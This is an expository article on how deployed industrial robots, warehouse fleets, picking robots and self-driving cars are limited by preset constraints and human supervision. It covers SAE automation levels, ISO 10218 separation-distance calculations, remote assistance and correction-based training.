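# Constrained and supervised autonomy in deployed robots and self-driving cars

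## What constrained and supervised autonomy mean

Constrained autonomy and supervised autonomy are the two usual ways to limit how much a commercial robot or automated vehicle must decide for itself. Under constrained autonomy, the machine makes its own decisions, but only within limits on place, task, speed or behaviour that people set beforehand, as with a welding arm behind a fence. Under supervised autonomy, the machine acts for itself while a person monitors it, approves its steps, responds to its queries or can override it, as when a car steers itself along a motorway while its driver watches the road. Most machines in service combine the two. A driverless taxi, for example, keeps to one part of a city and can also request help from a remote operator.

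"Constrained autonomy" and "supervised autonomy" have no standard definitions, and neither does "autonomy" itself. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 research papers and found that 238 used the word "autonomy" purely as a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those meant roughly that the robot runs without a human operator. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) prefers "semi-autonomous" for a machine that can work alone under some conditions but may need human help to reach its goal. Other researchers use "shared control", "adjustable autonomy" or "symbiotic autonomy", with overlapping meanings.

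SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of driving automation carmakers and lawmakers widely cite, has stopped using the word "autonomous." Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses "automated" instead, partly because "autonomous" obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. SAE calls a vehicle that needs to communicate with others for important functions "cooperative" rather than autonomous.

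### Four layers of decision

Engineers commonly sort a machine's decisions into layers. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes mission goals at the top, then the choice of behaviours, then motion plans, and at the bottom the feedback control that drives the motors. One of SAE International's examples is a delivery run in which a driverless truck, operating only in daytime, collects parts from a geo-fenced seaport and takes them along a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

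At the mission layer, a dispatcher would normally choose the load, the destination and the departure time. The route or behaviour layer covers which roads to take and whether to wait behind a stopped van or go round it. People have already chosen the roads for this truck, but a person could also decide in the moment how it should get past unexpected roadworks. Below that is the motion path, the exact line and speed over the next few seconds. A person could draw that line on a screen or choose between two that the software proposes. The control layer sets the steering angle and brake pressure, and a person can take part in it only by driving.

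The layers run at very different speeds, which largely explains where people are involved. In Gammelli and colleagues' example of a drone, the trajectory planner produces a new plan about 10 times a second and the flight controller corrects the motors about 200 times a second. Nobody can approve decisions at that rate, but a dispatcher can easily approve a destination.

The planning loop is the repeated choosing and revising of goals, routes and paths. A person who types in a truck's destination takes part in it, even if she never sees the truck move. So the claim that humans remain in the planning loop means little unless it specifies whether they choose the goals, the routes or the paths.

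### Two separate dimensions

People set constraints before the machine starts and supervise it while it runs. A designer can tighten either one without changing the other. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish human involvement before run time from human involvement during it. For road vehicles, SAE International likewise treats the division of work between driver and system as independent of the conditions in which the system operates.

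Designers can constrain a machine's behaviour or its surroundings. Kim and colleagues contrast a robot given the instructions "forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre" with a robot that receives only a destination and finds its own way. Constraining the surroundings has a similar effect because it leaves the machine fewer decisions to make. Gammelli and colleagues explain that robotic welding requires continuous feedback to be precise enough, so engineers do not write out the exact motor commands. They instead design the workspace together with the robot and plan how it should respond to the variations they expect.

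For road vehicles, this kind of limit is called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the stated conditions of road, weather, speed and hours in which an automated system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. SAE International notes that a company may set these limits for reasons of revenue or risk as well as technical capability, so they do not always show the most the technology can do.

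Four machines show how the dimensions come apart.

- **A fenced welding arm** has very tight constraints and almost no supervision. People intervene in the rare case that something on the line goes wrong.
- **A warehouse mobile robot**, which carries shelves or goods across a mapped floor, typically has somewhat looser limits, because it can choose a path or at least stop for an obstacle. Staff attend to it when it gets stuck and otherwise leave it alone.
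- **A car with driver assistance** may travel on a great many roads among traffic that nobody has arranged for it, and its driver has to supervise all the time. The driver also has to judge whether conditions suit the system, since features of this kind, unlike more automated ones, need not enforce their own domain.
- **A robotaxi** has a bounded service area and perhaps limits on weather. No one has to watch it continuously, but a person responds when it sends a request.

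A welding arm and a robotaxi both run for long periods without anyone at the controls, but they are very different machines because only the robotaxi encounters cyclists and has to decide how to respond to them.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and policymakers often describe supervision by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. A person *in the loop* approves each step before the machine takes it. A person *on the loop* watches the machine act and can veto or stop it. When the person is *out of the loop*, the machine decides and acts without human involvement at run time. Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe a supervisor who is nominally watching but has lost track of what the machine is doing.

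An early project at NASA's Johnson Space Center had versions of all of these. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) described control software with a planning layer, a sequencing layer and a layer of basic skills such as grasping. It listed five degrees of human control. In pure teleoperation, the person commands every movement and bypasses the software. In guided control, the person leads throughout, with help from skills such as obstacle avoidance. In traded control, the robot does most of the task and a person does the difficult parts. In supervisory control, a person constantly watches the robot and can stop or correct it. In teaming, the person and the robot exchange goals as members of one team. So in this design, the less the person controlled, the higher the layer at which she gave instructions.

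In their semi-autonomous mode, which they tried in a simulated space station, the software asked before every basic action whether the robot or the human should carry it out. In one case the paper describes, the user takes over a grasp and commands the wrong arm, which picks up a fire extinguisher. The software keeps waiting for the correct arm to close, the user notices, and the task continues, but the robot now has a fire extinguisher in its other hand. It can account for this only because the programmers had added a camera check of the other arms after any human grasp. The machine's model of the world may go out of date each time a person takes a turn, and Kortenkamp and colleagues regarded handing control back as a source of danger.

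Many commercial machines work alone until they get stuck and then ask a person for help, a pattern that none of the three phrases captures well. Zilberstein points out that such a machine has to survive until help arrives. He calls its condition a "live state" if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and a "dead end" if it cannot. NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities, keeps its battery charged and waits for engineers on Earth to send a new plan. A rover that can no longer charge its flat battery has reached a dead end. Zilberstein calls a system "strong" only if it plans with human help in mind and always stays safe, even when that help comes late or contains mistakes. Waiting safely is much harder for a car in traffic than for a rover on an empty plain.

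### Scales of automation

The best-known attempt to grade all this comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who proposed ten levels in a 1978 report on undersea robots. In the condensed form that later writers usually cite, they run as follows:

1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
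4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it determines that it should.
10. It decides and acts on everything, and disregards the person.

Level 5 is in-the-loop control, and Level 6 is close to on-the-loop control. The scale mostly measures who makes a single decision, so Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers grade four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action.

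A case from SAE International shows why the separation helps. A driverless vehicle stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A person far away looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle gathers the information and carries out the action, while the person does the analysis and makes the decision, and a single number between 1 and 10 can't describe that division of work.

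### The SAE levels of driving automation

Road vehicles have their own scale, which divides up the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. SAE International calls this work the dynamic driving task. The task excludes choosing the destination and deciding when to travel, so the levels don't cover the mission layer. The scale also covers who provides the fallback, meaning who responds when the system fails or the vehicle is about to leave its ODD.

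| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
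| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The largest change for the person comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver must supervise the car at all times, however well it steers. From Level 3 up, the hardware and software count as an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task within its domain while engaged. A Level 3 user may stop watching the road but must stay receptive to the ADS's requests for help, as a person can notice a phone ringing without watching it. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after such a request, and the user then takes over.

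At Level 4 the user can be asleep, so if the vehicle cannot continue, the ADS itself has to bring it to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on would qualify, and stopping in the lane could too, depending on the failure and the circumstances. The risk is "minimal" only compared with the other available outcomes, so the vehicle may still be in danger. Level 5 removes the ODD limits, but a Level 5 vehicle may still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, as a sensible human driver would.

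Manufacturers assign these levels according to what they intend the system to do. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish a system's level from the outside. A prototype intended for Level 4 therefore remains Level 4 during road tests with a safety driver, who watches the system from inside the vehicle and takes over if it errs. The level describes the design of the finished product and does not show how many people are currently supervising the vehicle.

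### Remote assistance and remote driving

The table does not cover people who work with the vehicle remotely. SAE International distinguishes two roles for them. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the ADS information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS continues to perform the entire driving task. The person might identify the empty bag, or give the vehicle a new pathway round some roadworks. In *remote driving*, which many people call teleoperation, the person performs some or all of the driving task in real time. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, makes the same distinction in its best-practice guidance, describing remote assistance as guidance or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle".

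A person who only watches a video feed, with a button to stop the vehicle in an emergency, is hard to classify. BSI (2023), the British national standards body, defines remote driving to include monitoring the road from beyond line of sight with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention, and it excludes any such intervention from remote assistance. On this view, the person is driving remotely if safety depends on them reacting in time, even if they never touch a steering wheel.

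SAE International classes a vehicle as Level 3 if it occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even when nobody is on board. A Level 4 vehicle may ask for advice any number of times, provided that it can reach a minimal risk condition without an answer.

### Why a single ladder misleads

On any of these scales, more autonomy does not necessarily mean fewer people. A Level 4 robotaxi may still request guidance from people during a trip. A robot with a fixed program has nobody involved at run time and would score very high on a scale of human absence, yet it makes hardly any decisions because people did its planning beforehand.

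Kim and colleagues object in particular to scales on which human and robot involvement must add up to 100%, so that 90% human means 10% robot. A drone swarm, for example, can require a lot from its operator while also doing a lot of goal-directed work itself. They suspect that unclear terms have also led to conflicting findings. One study reported that people trust a more autonomous robot more, and another reported that they trust it less. Kim and colleagues read the first study as measuring how rarely a human intervened, and the second as measuring how sophisticated the robot's thinking appeared.

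SAE International acknowledges that its levels simplify by combining role and domain into one series. An accurate description of a system at any level from 1 to 4 must also state its operational design domain (ODD). Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International therefore describes the levels as names for different arrangements, not as a ranking by merit or sophistication.

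### How common constraints are

Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that most deployed autonomous systems work under significant constraints on their environment, on the people they deal with (their "stakeholders"), or on both. A maintenance robot on a solar farm, for instance, works inside a fence and has little to do with people. They regard many such limits as deliberate and appropriate engineering choices that make a system feasible to deploy and possible to certify.

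The conclusion fits everything above, but the evidence for it is fairly narrow. It comes from a five-day workshop in June 2024, where 30 participants, largely academic researchers, organised their discussion around 11 case studies. Those cases are not a sample of machines in commercial service. One is a robotics competition in a simulated warehouse, and another is a hospital triage system that nobody had yet evaluated with real patients. Farrell and colleagues base "most" on the considered judgement of specialists rather than a count of deployments.

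By a rough count from their comparison, people supervise the machine, share its task or keep the final decision in seven of the 11 cases, including a firefighting drone, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. In the nuclear case, people define the mission goals and remain responsible for safety, while the robot carries out the inspection autonomously. Users of the household robot can define new behaviours for it in advance.

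## Factories and warehouses: limiting what the robot can meet

A person supervising an industrial robot would mainly have to notice when somebody gets too close and stop the machine in time. Factories mostly use fences, locks and sensors for this instead. They can do so because the engineers who lay out the workplace also decide which parts arrive, how they lie and where people walk. In most situations the engineers haven't planned for, such as a jammed part or a visitor on the wrong side of a line, the robot only needs to stop.

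Even a fixed arm needs more than a way to stop, because it can sag under its own weight if it loses power. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. It found that the new edition specifically requires manufacturers to make the arm hold a safe position in a power failure.

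### A robot behind a fence

People decide almost everything about a fenced welding cell before it runs. An integrator, the company that assembles the robot, its tools and its guarding into a working cell, programs the robot's path, builds the fixture that holds each part and puts up the fence. The integrator can also shrink the space the arm can physically reach. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* describes mechanical stops on the robot's axes, which limit the damage a faulty arm can do.

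The robot only has to correct its line as a sensor follows the seam, and wait until a part is in the fixture.

The arm stops when someone opens the gate or presses an emergency-stop button, or when the safety circuit has a fault. Closing the gate does not restart the arm, because one worker could close it while another is still inside. Someone has to check the cell, press a reset button outside the fence and then start the cycle. The function that prevents an automatic restart is called a restart interlock. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition defines it as a separate safety function, which the 2011 edition did not.

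Sometimes a person has to be inside the fence with the power on, for instance to teach the robot a new path. The arm then normally moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the person supervises it closely while holding an enabling device, a switch that permits movement only in its middle position. A startled person may let go of the switch or clench it, and either action stops the arm.

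The standard also limits who can be nearby. Part 2, which is for integrators, excludes any place where the public or "non-working adults" have access (ISO, 2025). The safeguards are designed for adults at work, whom an employer can train and instruct.

### Taking the fence away

Fences take up floor space and keep out people who could do part of the job better than the robot. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes three designs for a single task, fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage. Some of the fasteners are hard to reach, so it makes sense for people and robots to divide them up. One design has a fence, another has sensors at fixed points around a shared area, and in the third the robot works inside a safety space that moves with it.

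ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set out how to run a robot without a fence, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated most of it. The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that collaboration is now a property of the whole application, because an arm that is safe on its own can be dangerous when it holds a blade.

One method, *power and force limiting*, permits contact but limits its force. The standard gives pressure and force limits for 29 regions of the body, and it distinguishes a blow from which the person can recoil from contact that traps a body part. The integrator has to measure the forces, and the robot usually has to move slowly.

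The other main method, *speed and separation monitoring*, keeps the robot far enough away to stop before it touches anyone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and a wider warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person reaches the protective field.

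People set the task, the top speed and the edges of the fields in advance, and the machine only adjusts its speed to the distance it measures. In many such cells, the robot may resume by itself once the person has moved away, if the sensors cover every spot where someone could be standing. Otherwise, a person has to reset it, as in a fenced cell.

### The protective separation distance

Separation monitoring depends on calculating how close a person may come before the robot has to brake. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

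$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S$ is the protective separation distance, and every other term is a distance that contributes to it.

- $S_h$ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and comes to a stop.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before the brakes take effect.
- $S_s$ is how far the robot moves while braking.
- $C$ is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand or other body part can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
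- $Z_d$ allows for error in the measured position of the person.
- $Z_r$ allows for error in the measured position of the robot.

The formula now stands in a normative annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, so an integrator who claims to meet the standard has to use it.

In this illustrative example, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed engineers normally assume if they cannot measure it. The robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes to a halt in 0.4 seconds at constant deceleration. The last three terms of the formula add up to 0.2 m.

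The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m before the robot stops. The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m while reacting. It then covers 0.2 m while braking, because its average speed during a steady stop is half its starting speed. With the allowances, the total is 1.3 m, more than half of which is the person's walking.

| Illustrative case | $S_h$ | $S_r$ | $S_s$ | Allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
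| As above | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |
| Reaction takes 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s | 1.12 m | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 1.82 m |
| Braking takes 0.8 s instead of 0.4 s | 1.44 m | 0.10 m | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 2.14 m |
| Robot moves at 2.0 m/s, with the same deceleration | 1.44 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m | 0.20 m | 2.64 m |

Doubling the robot's speed roughly doubles the distance. The arm needs twice as long to stop, and the person keeps walking the whole time.

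*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges the calculation to give the highest safe speed at the current distance. With the numbers from the first row, the robot may approach at 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.3 m away and at about 0.7 m/s when the person is 1.0 m away. It must have stopped by the time the distance is 0.36 m.

A calculated separation distance is only as reliable as its assumptions. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) reports a distance of only 0.35 m for a small laboratory arm. The distance was short partly because the arm was slow and stopped quickly, and partly because the experimenters assumed that people would approach at 0.8 m/s in the small workspace. With the usual assumption of 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need about 0.53 m.

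### What the distance costs

A long separation distance takes up floor space, and it reduces output if people often walk through the field. Bajrami and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart describe the trade-off. A large field allows the robot to move fast, but it reaches into areas where people pass on other business, and each of them makes the robot stop and restart. A small field catches fewer passers-by, but the robot has to run more slowly unless it can brake harder, which heavy arms often can't do because of the strain on the drive and the load. The most productive field size is usually somewhere in between and depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is new.

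The method uses a camera to record where people go over several shifts. Software replays those movements against each permissible field and counts the stops each would have caused. It then recommends the field that would result in the least working time lost to stops and reduced speed combined.

They tried this in two working production cells. In one, the recommended safety distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average during the test. The gain is plausible, but two cells is a very small sample, and confidentiality agreements kept most of the data out of the paper.

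The camera never controls the robot. A safety engineer reviews its recommendation and puts any change through the usual acceptance procedure, so a camera error can lead to a bad recommendation but cannot weaken the installed protection. The two companies allowed the trial only on that condition. Bajrami and colleagues could not find a third company to take part, partly because of concerns about data protection and partly because changing an approved cell requires a new risk assessment. They also cite a survey of German integrators in which 75% said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a working cell with new data.

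Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that ordinary scanners cannot distinguish a person from a delivery vehicle, so the arm slows down for both, even when nobody is at risk. They propose a shorter separation distance for vehicles, because a collision with one would cost only money, and they tested thermal cameras that detected people up to four metres away. The shorter distance is safe only if the camera never mistakes a person for a vehicle, which is much harder than detecting that something is there.

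### Why the safety controller is separate from the planner

The software that plans a robot's movements is normally separate from the equipment that stops the robot. The planner may be complex, and its makers may update it often. The safety controller makes a few simple checks, such as whether the gate is closed, the arm is below its speed limit and the protective field is empty. If a check fails, the controller stops the robot, whatever the planner has commanded.

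Engineers separate the safety controller from the planner so that the planner can make a mistake without the robot hitting anyone. They keep the controller simple so that they can show how reliable it is. For all but small, slow, weak robots, ISO 10218:2025 sets a default of *performance level d*, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A manufacturer can show that a scanner, a pair of redundant circuits and a brake meet this requirement, but nobody can currently show it for a large neural network, because the network has too many possible inputs to test and its internal workings do not reduce to rules that an assessor can check.

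Motion software that avoids people well does not guarantee that a robot keeps the required distance. In the laboratory study of the small arm, the robot retreated from people's hands as though a spring were pushing it away. In trials of over a minute each, it still spent an average of 0.5 to 4.6 seconds closer than the 0.35 m limit, depending on how strong the experimenters made the spring. An independent safety controller would have stopped the robot each time it crossed that limit.

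Learned software could also help detect people, but the separation is harder to maintain there. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) used neural networks to locate individual body parts, so that a robot could move faster near an arm than near a head. This cut the cycle time of a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe their work as a feasibility study, not a certified system. The safety standards require the worst-case reaction time, including the effects of hardware faults, whereas Bricher and Müller measured each network's delays for five minutes.

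Planners built on general-purpose AI models make the separation more important. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes a design in which such a model interprets a request and chooses the robot's next steps, while a fast monitor outside the model watches for people and can slow or stop the robot under predefined rules. The design has no record in factories yet. The paper also allows the monitor to use a small vision-language model, which would make the monitor as hard to check as the planner.

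The separation works only if the robot can stop without relying on the planner. A fixed arm can, but a two-legged robot has to keep its balance while stopping. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that the stopping time depends on uncertified balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride. The paper could therefore give only a worst-case bound from measurements, not a certified distance.

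### Fleets of mobile robots

ISO 10218-2 does not cover robots on mobile platforms. Driverless industrial trucks, including most warehouse robots, have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. Broadly, it requires the vehicle to detect a person in its path and stop before hitting them. The site's operator must also mark out zones on the floor, with stricter conditions where a vehicle could trap somebody against a wall or a rack.

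The people who set up a fleet decide where the lanes run, how fast robots may go in each area, where the robots hand over goods and where staff may walk. In one common design, the robots carry shelves around an enclosed floor and people stay at picking stations along its edge. The enclosure keeps people and robots apart, like the fence round a welding cell, but over a much larger area.

Central software does most of the planning for the warehouse's robots. It receives orders from the stock system and assigns each one to a robot, usually weighing distance against remaining battery charge. It reserves stretches of lane so that two robots do not enter the same junction together. It also decides when each robot charges, since a fleet that all ran low at once would stop work in the building. Each robot follows its route, keeps its position and brakes for obstacles.

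If a box falls off a shelf and blocks a lane, the nearest robot stops and reports it. The software sends the other robots round the box, but a worker has to remove it. The worker tells the system to close that part of the floor, waits until the robots there have stopped, walks in to pick up the box, and then reopens the area. So floor staff mostly get involved in planning when something goes wrong, and they do not approve routes.

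*Toward Self-Organizing Production Logistics* (Klein, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues that central planning relies on stable processes and good information, and reacts poorly to disturbances. Robots that make more decisions locally can adapt faster, but choices that suit one robot may be bad for the whole site. The paper proposes combining local agents with shared coordination, while people interpret ambiguous situations and handle exceptions. It presents a conceptual design with a laboratory demonstrator, so it does not show how such a system would perform in a busy warehouse.

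### How many robots, and how many injuries

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 540,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024 and roughly 4.7 million in service. Most of them probably work behind guards of some kind. According to a figure cited in *Flexible sensor concept and an integrated collision sensing for efficient human-robot collaboration*, traditional industrial robots made up more than 95% of those installed between 2017 and 2019. The collaborative share may have grown since then, but it was very low to begin with.

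Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, that its robots worked at more than 300 sites, and that it expected a new AI model for coordinating their movement to improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Many of these robots are drive units that carry shelves along routes chosen by central software, so their number is a poor measure of autonomy.

Deaths are rare relative to these numbers. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots that struck somebody while moving under their own power, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. This fits how the safeguards work, since a fence protects people who stay outside it and maintenance workers have to go in.

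Collisions are only a small part of the injury problem in warehouses. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found fewer severe injuries at the robotic sites but more less-serious ones. They attribute this to robots taking over some of the heavy and hazardous work while the remaining people do faster and more repetitive tasks. The comparison cannot completely separate the effect of the robots from that of Amazon's work targets, which also affect how fast people pick. Still, keeping robots a set distance from workers does not prevent strain injuries caused by shelves arriving too quickly.

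### What the limits cannot absorb

Constraint works as long as the workplace matches the one the engineers planned for. A new rack can hide a walkway from a scanner, and moving a machine half a metre can leave a gap where somebody could get trapped. The robot may be unable to recognise either change as dangerous. This is why a changed cell needs a new risk assessment, and why the limits are expensive to alter even when everyone agrees they are too tight.

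Robots can also fail when they handle unfamiliar goods. A fixed program works only with the part and position it was written for. Learned vision tolerates more variety, but *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that current methods can still miss objects that are partly covered or in a new scene. A safety controller won't catch these mistakes, because a robot holding the wrong item at a permitted speed hasn't broken any of the controller's rules. A person has to resolve the failed pick, and in some warehouses they now do so remotely.

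The safeguards are designed to protect people who are in the wrong place, usually by stopping the robot. They are much less effective when people bypass them on purpose. A worker who loses production time whenever a light curtain trips has a reason to tape over the sensor or climb around it, and the controller will then report that the cell is empty. ISO 10218-2:2025 includes new guidance on preventing this at stations where people load and unload parts by hand.

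## Picking robots and humanoids: people who step in when a task fails

Safety controllers don't prevent failed picks, which are routine in parcel warehouses because nobody controls everything that arrives on the belt. The manufacturer chooses the size and colour of a box, the shipping company adds the label, and the designs change for the holidays. Plus One Robotics sells picking robots together with remote help for them. Its *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* describes rubbish from burst packages and long rolls of paper tangled with parcels. The company argues that designing a robot for every such object would cost too much, so a person should deal with whatever the robot can't.

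### One failed pick, step by step

A picking robot might use an arm with a suction gripper to move parcels from a pile onto a sorting belt. Its software photographs the pile, finds the boundaries between parcels, scores the places where the gripper could attach, and tries the best one. The robot may get stuck before it moves if no place scores above the threshold engineers set, or after it tries to grip a parcel if the vacuum sensor detects that the gripper never sealed.

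Some failures are harder to notice. In an example from *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a grasping program reports success while the wrist camera shows the object still on the shelf. The paper therefore proposes checking separately whether the robot accepted the command, whether it finished moving, whether the object moved, and whether the result is what the user wanted. A robot that runs on a learned policy, meaning a neural network that turns camera images into movements, may have no grasp score to check. For such robots, the dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proposes monitors that look for inconsistent movements and stalled progress and don't need examples of earlier failures.

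The robot usually retries a failed pick by itself, perhaps from another side. If that fails too, the robot stops and sends its camera image to an operator, who may be in another city. The operator clicks on a flat part of the parcel, and the software plans the arm's path to that point. The safety controller stays active, so a bad click should at worst cause a dropped parcel. If the pick succeeds, the robot goes on to the next parcel, and the system stores the image, the click and the outcome. If the pick fails again, the operator can skip the parcel or call someone on site.

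Plus One Robotics says that its operators respond in two to five seconds and that remote help resolves more than 98% of the problems it encounters. In 2023, in a sample of 60 robots at five customers, operators helped with 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or about one in 66. Although the robots made more than 98% of picks without help, each one needed help roughly 170 times a day if those 60 robots made all the picks.

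These are a vendor's figures for its own service, and the financial ones are inconsistent. The company estimates that 300,000 interventions cost $15 million if local staff carry them out and $750,000 if remote operators do, a saving of $47.50 each. At that rate, 3.8 million interventions would save about $180 million, but the company reports savings of nearly $5 million. Perhaps most of those failures would never have needed a visit from local staff. The number of interventions is probably more reliable than the savings figure, since the system can log each intervention.

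### From a click to a walk across the warehouse

| Form of help | What the person does | What the robot still does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among options | Selects one of several grasps that the software proposes | Plans and makes the movement |
| Marking a target | Clicks on a grasp point or outlines an object | Plans and makes the movement |
| Teleoperation | Steers the arm continuously from a distance | Keeps within its speed and force limits |
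| Manual reset | Clears, repairs or restarts the machine on site | Nothing until the restart |

Choosing among options is quick but useless if all the options are bad. Marking a target works even when the software hasn't recognised the object. The arm stands still while it waits for either answer, so a slow connection delays the movement but doesn't make it less accurate.

Teleoperation can handle fiddlier problems, such as freeing a snagged bag, but it occupies the operator for the whole movement and needs video with very little delay. In the most direct version, used in the laboratory set-up in *UniIntervene* (2026), the operator pushes a SpaceMouse, a small knob that moves in every direction, and the resulting velocity command overrides the policy.

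Remote operators cannot lift a parcel off the floor or replace a torn suction cup. Plus One Robotics accepts that customers will almost always need some staff on site, but points out that those staff take a while to reach a stopped robot in a 500,000-square-foot warehouse.

Academic research offers little guidance on which form of help works best in industry. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, covers 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 on systems that combine a person's input with a robot's. Only nine of the papers concerned industrial robots, and 41 had fewer than two participants. Companies therefore probably rely mostly on their own experience.

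The helper can also be another AI model. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trained π0.5, a fast robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, to call OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra when it struggles. On one group of tests, π0.5 took 8.25 actions a second in episodes where it made no call, about the same as when it had no option to call. The average over all recorded episodes was only 2.58 actions a second, because the robot had to wait for Astra's answers. A model like Astra could take over some of the operators' work, but for now its help is slow.

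### How a correction becomes training data

A policy that learns only by copying people tends to compound its mistakes, because the people who demonstrate the task rarely make any and so give it few examples of how to recover. For example, a slightly crooked grasp leaves the object in a position that never came up in the demonstrations, which makes the next movement worse.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published the standard remedy in 2011. They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation".

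1. Train a policy on human demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have an expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

DAgger's benefit grows with the length of the task. If a policy that copies demonstrations has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making an error at each of $T$ steps, its total loss can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$, because one early error can spoil every later step. With DAgger, the loss grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon T$, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited further loss. Doubling the task's length can therefore quadruple the loss under plain copying, but only about double it under DAgger.

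Labeling every instant of an arm's movement is impractical for a person, so robotics teams often use a *human-gated* version, in which a person watches the robot, takes over when it is going wrong, and then hands control back. The recording of the takeover serves as the correction. An operator who teleoperates a stuck warehouse robot produces much the same data.

*Recova* (2026) tried this on four tasks, including stacking rings and packing a pencil box. DAgger raised mean success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. On a task that involved drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes is a very small sample, and a policy that needed help a third of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting through all seven without it. In a later 14-minute session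 on four stations at once, the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people controlled the robots for 11% of the combined time.

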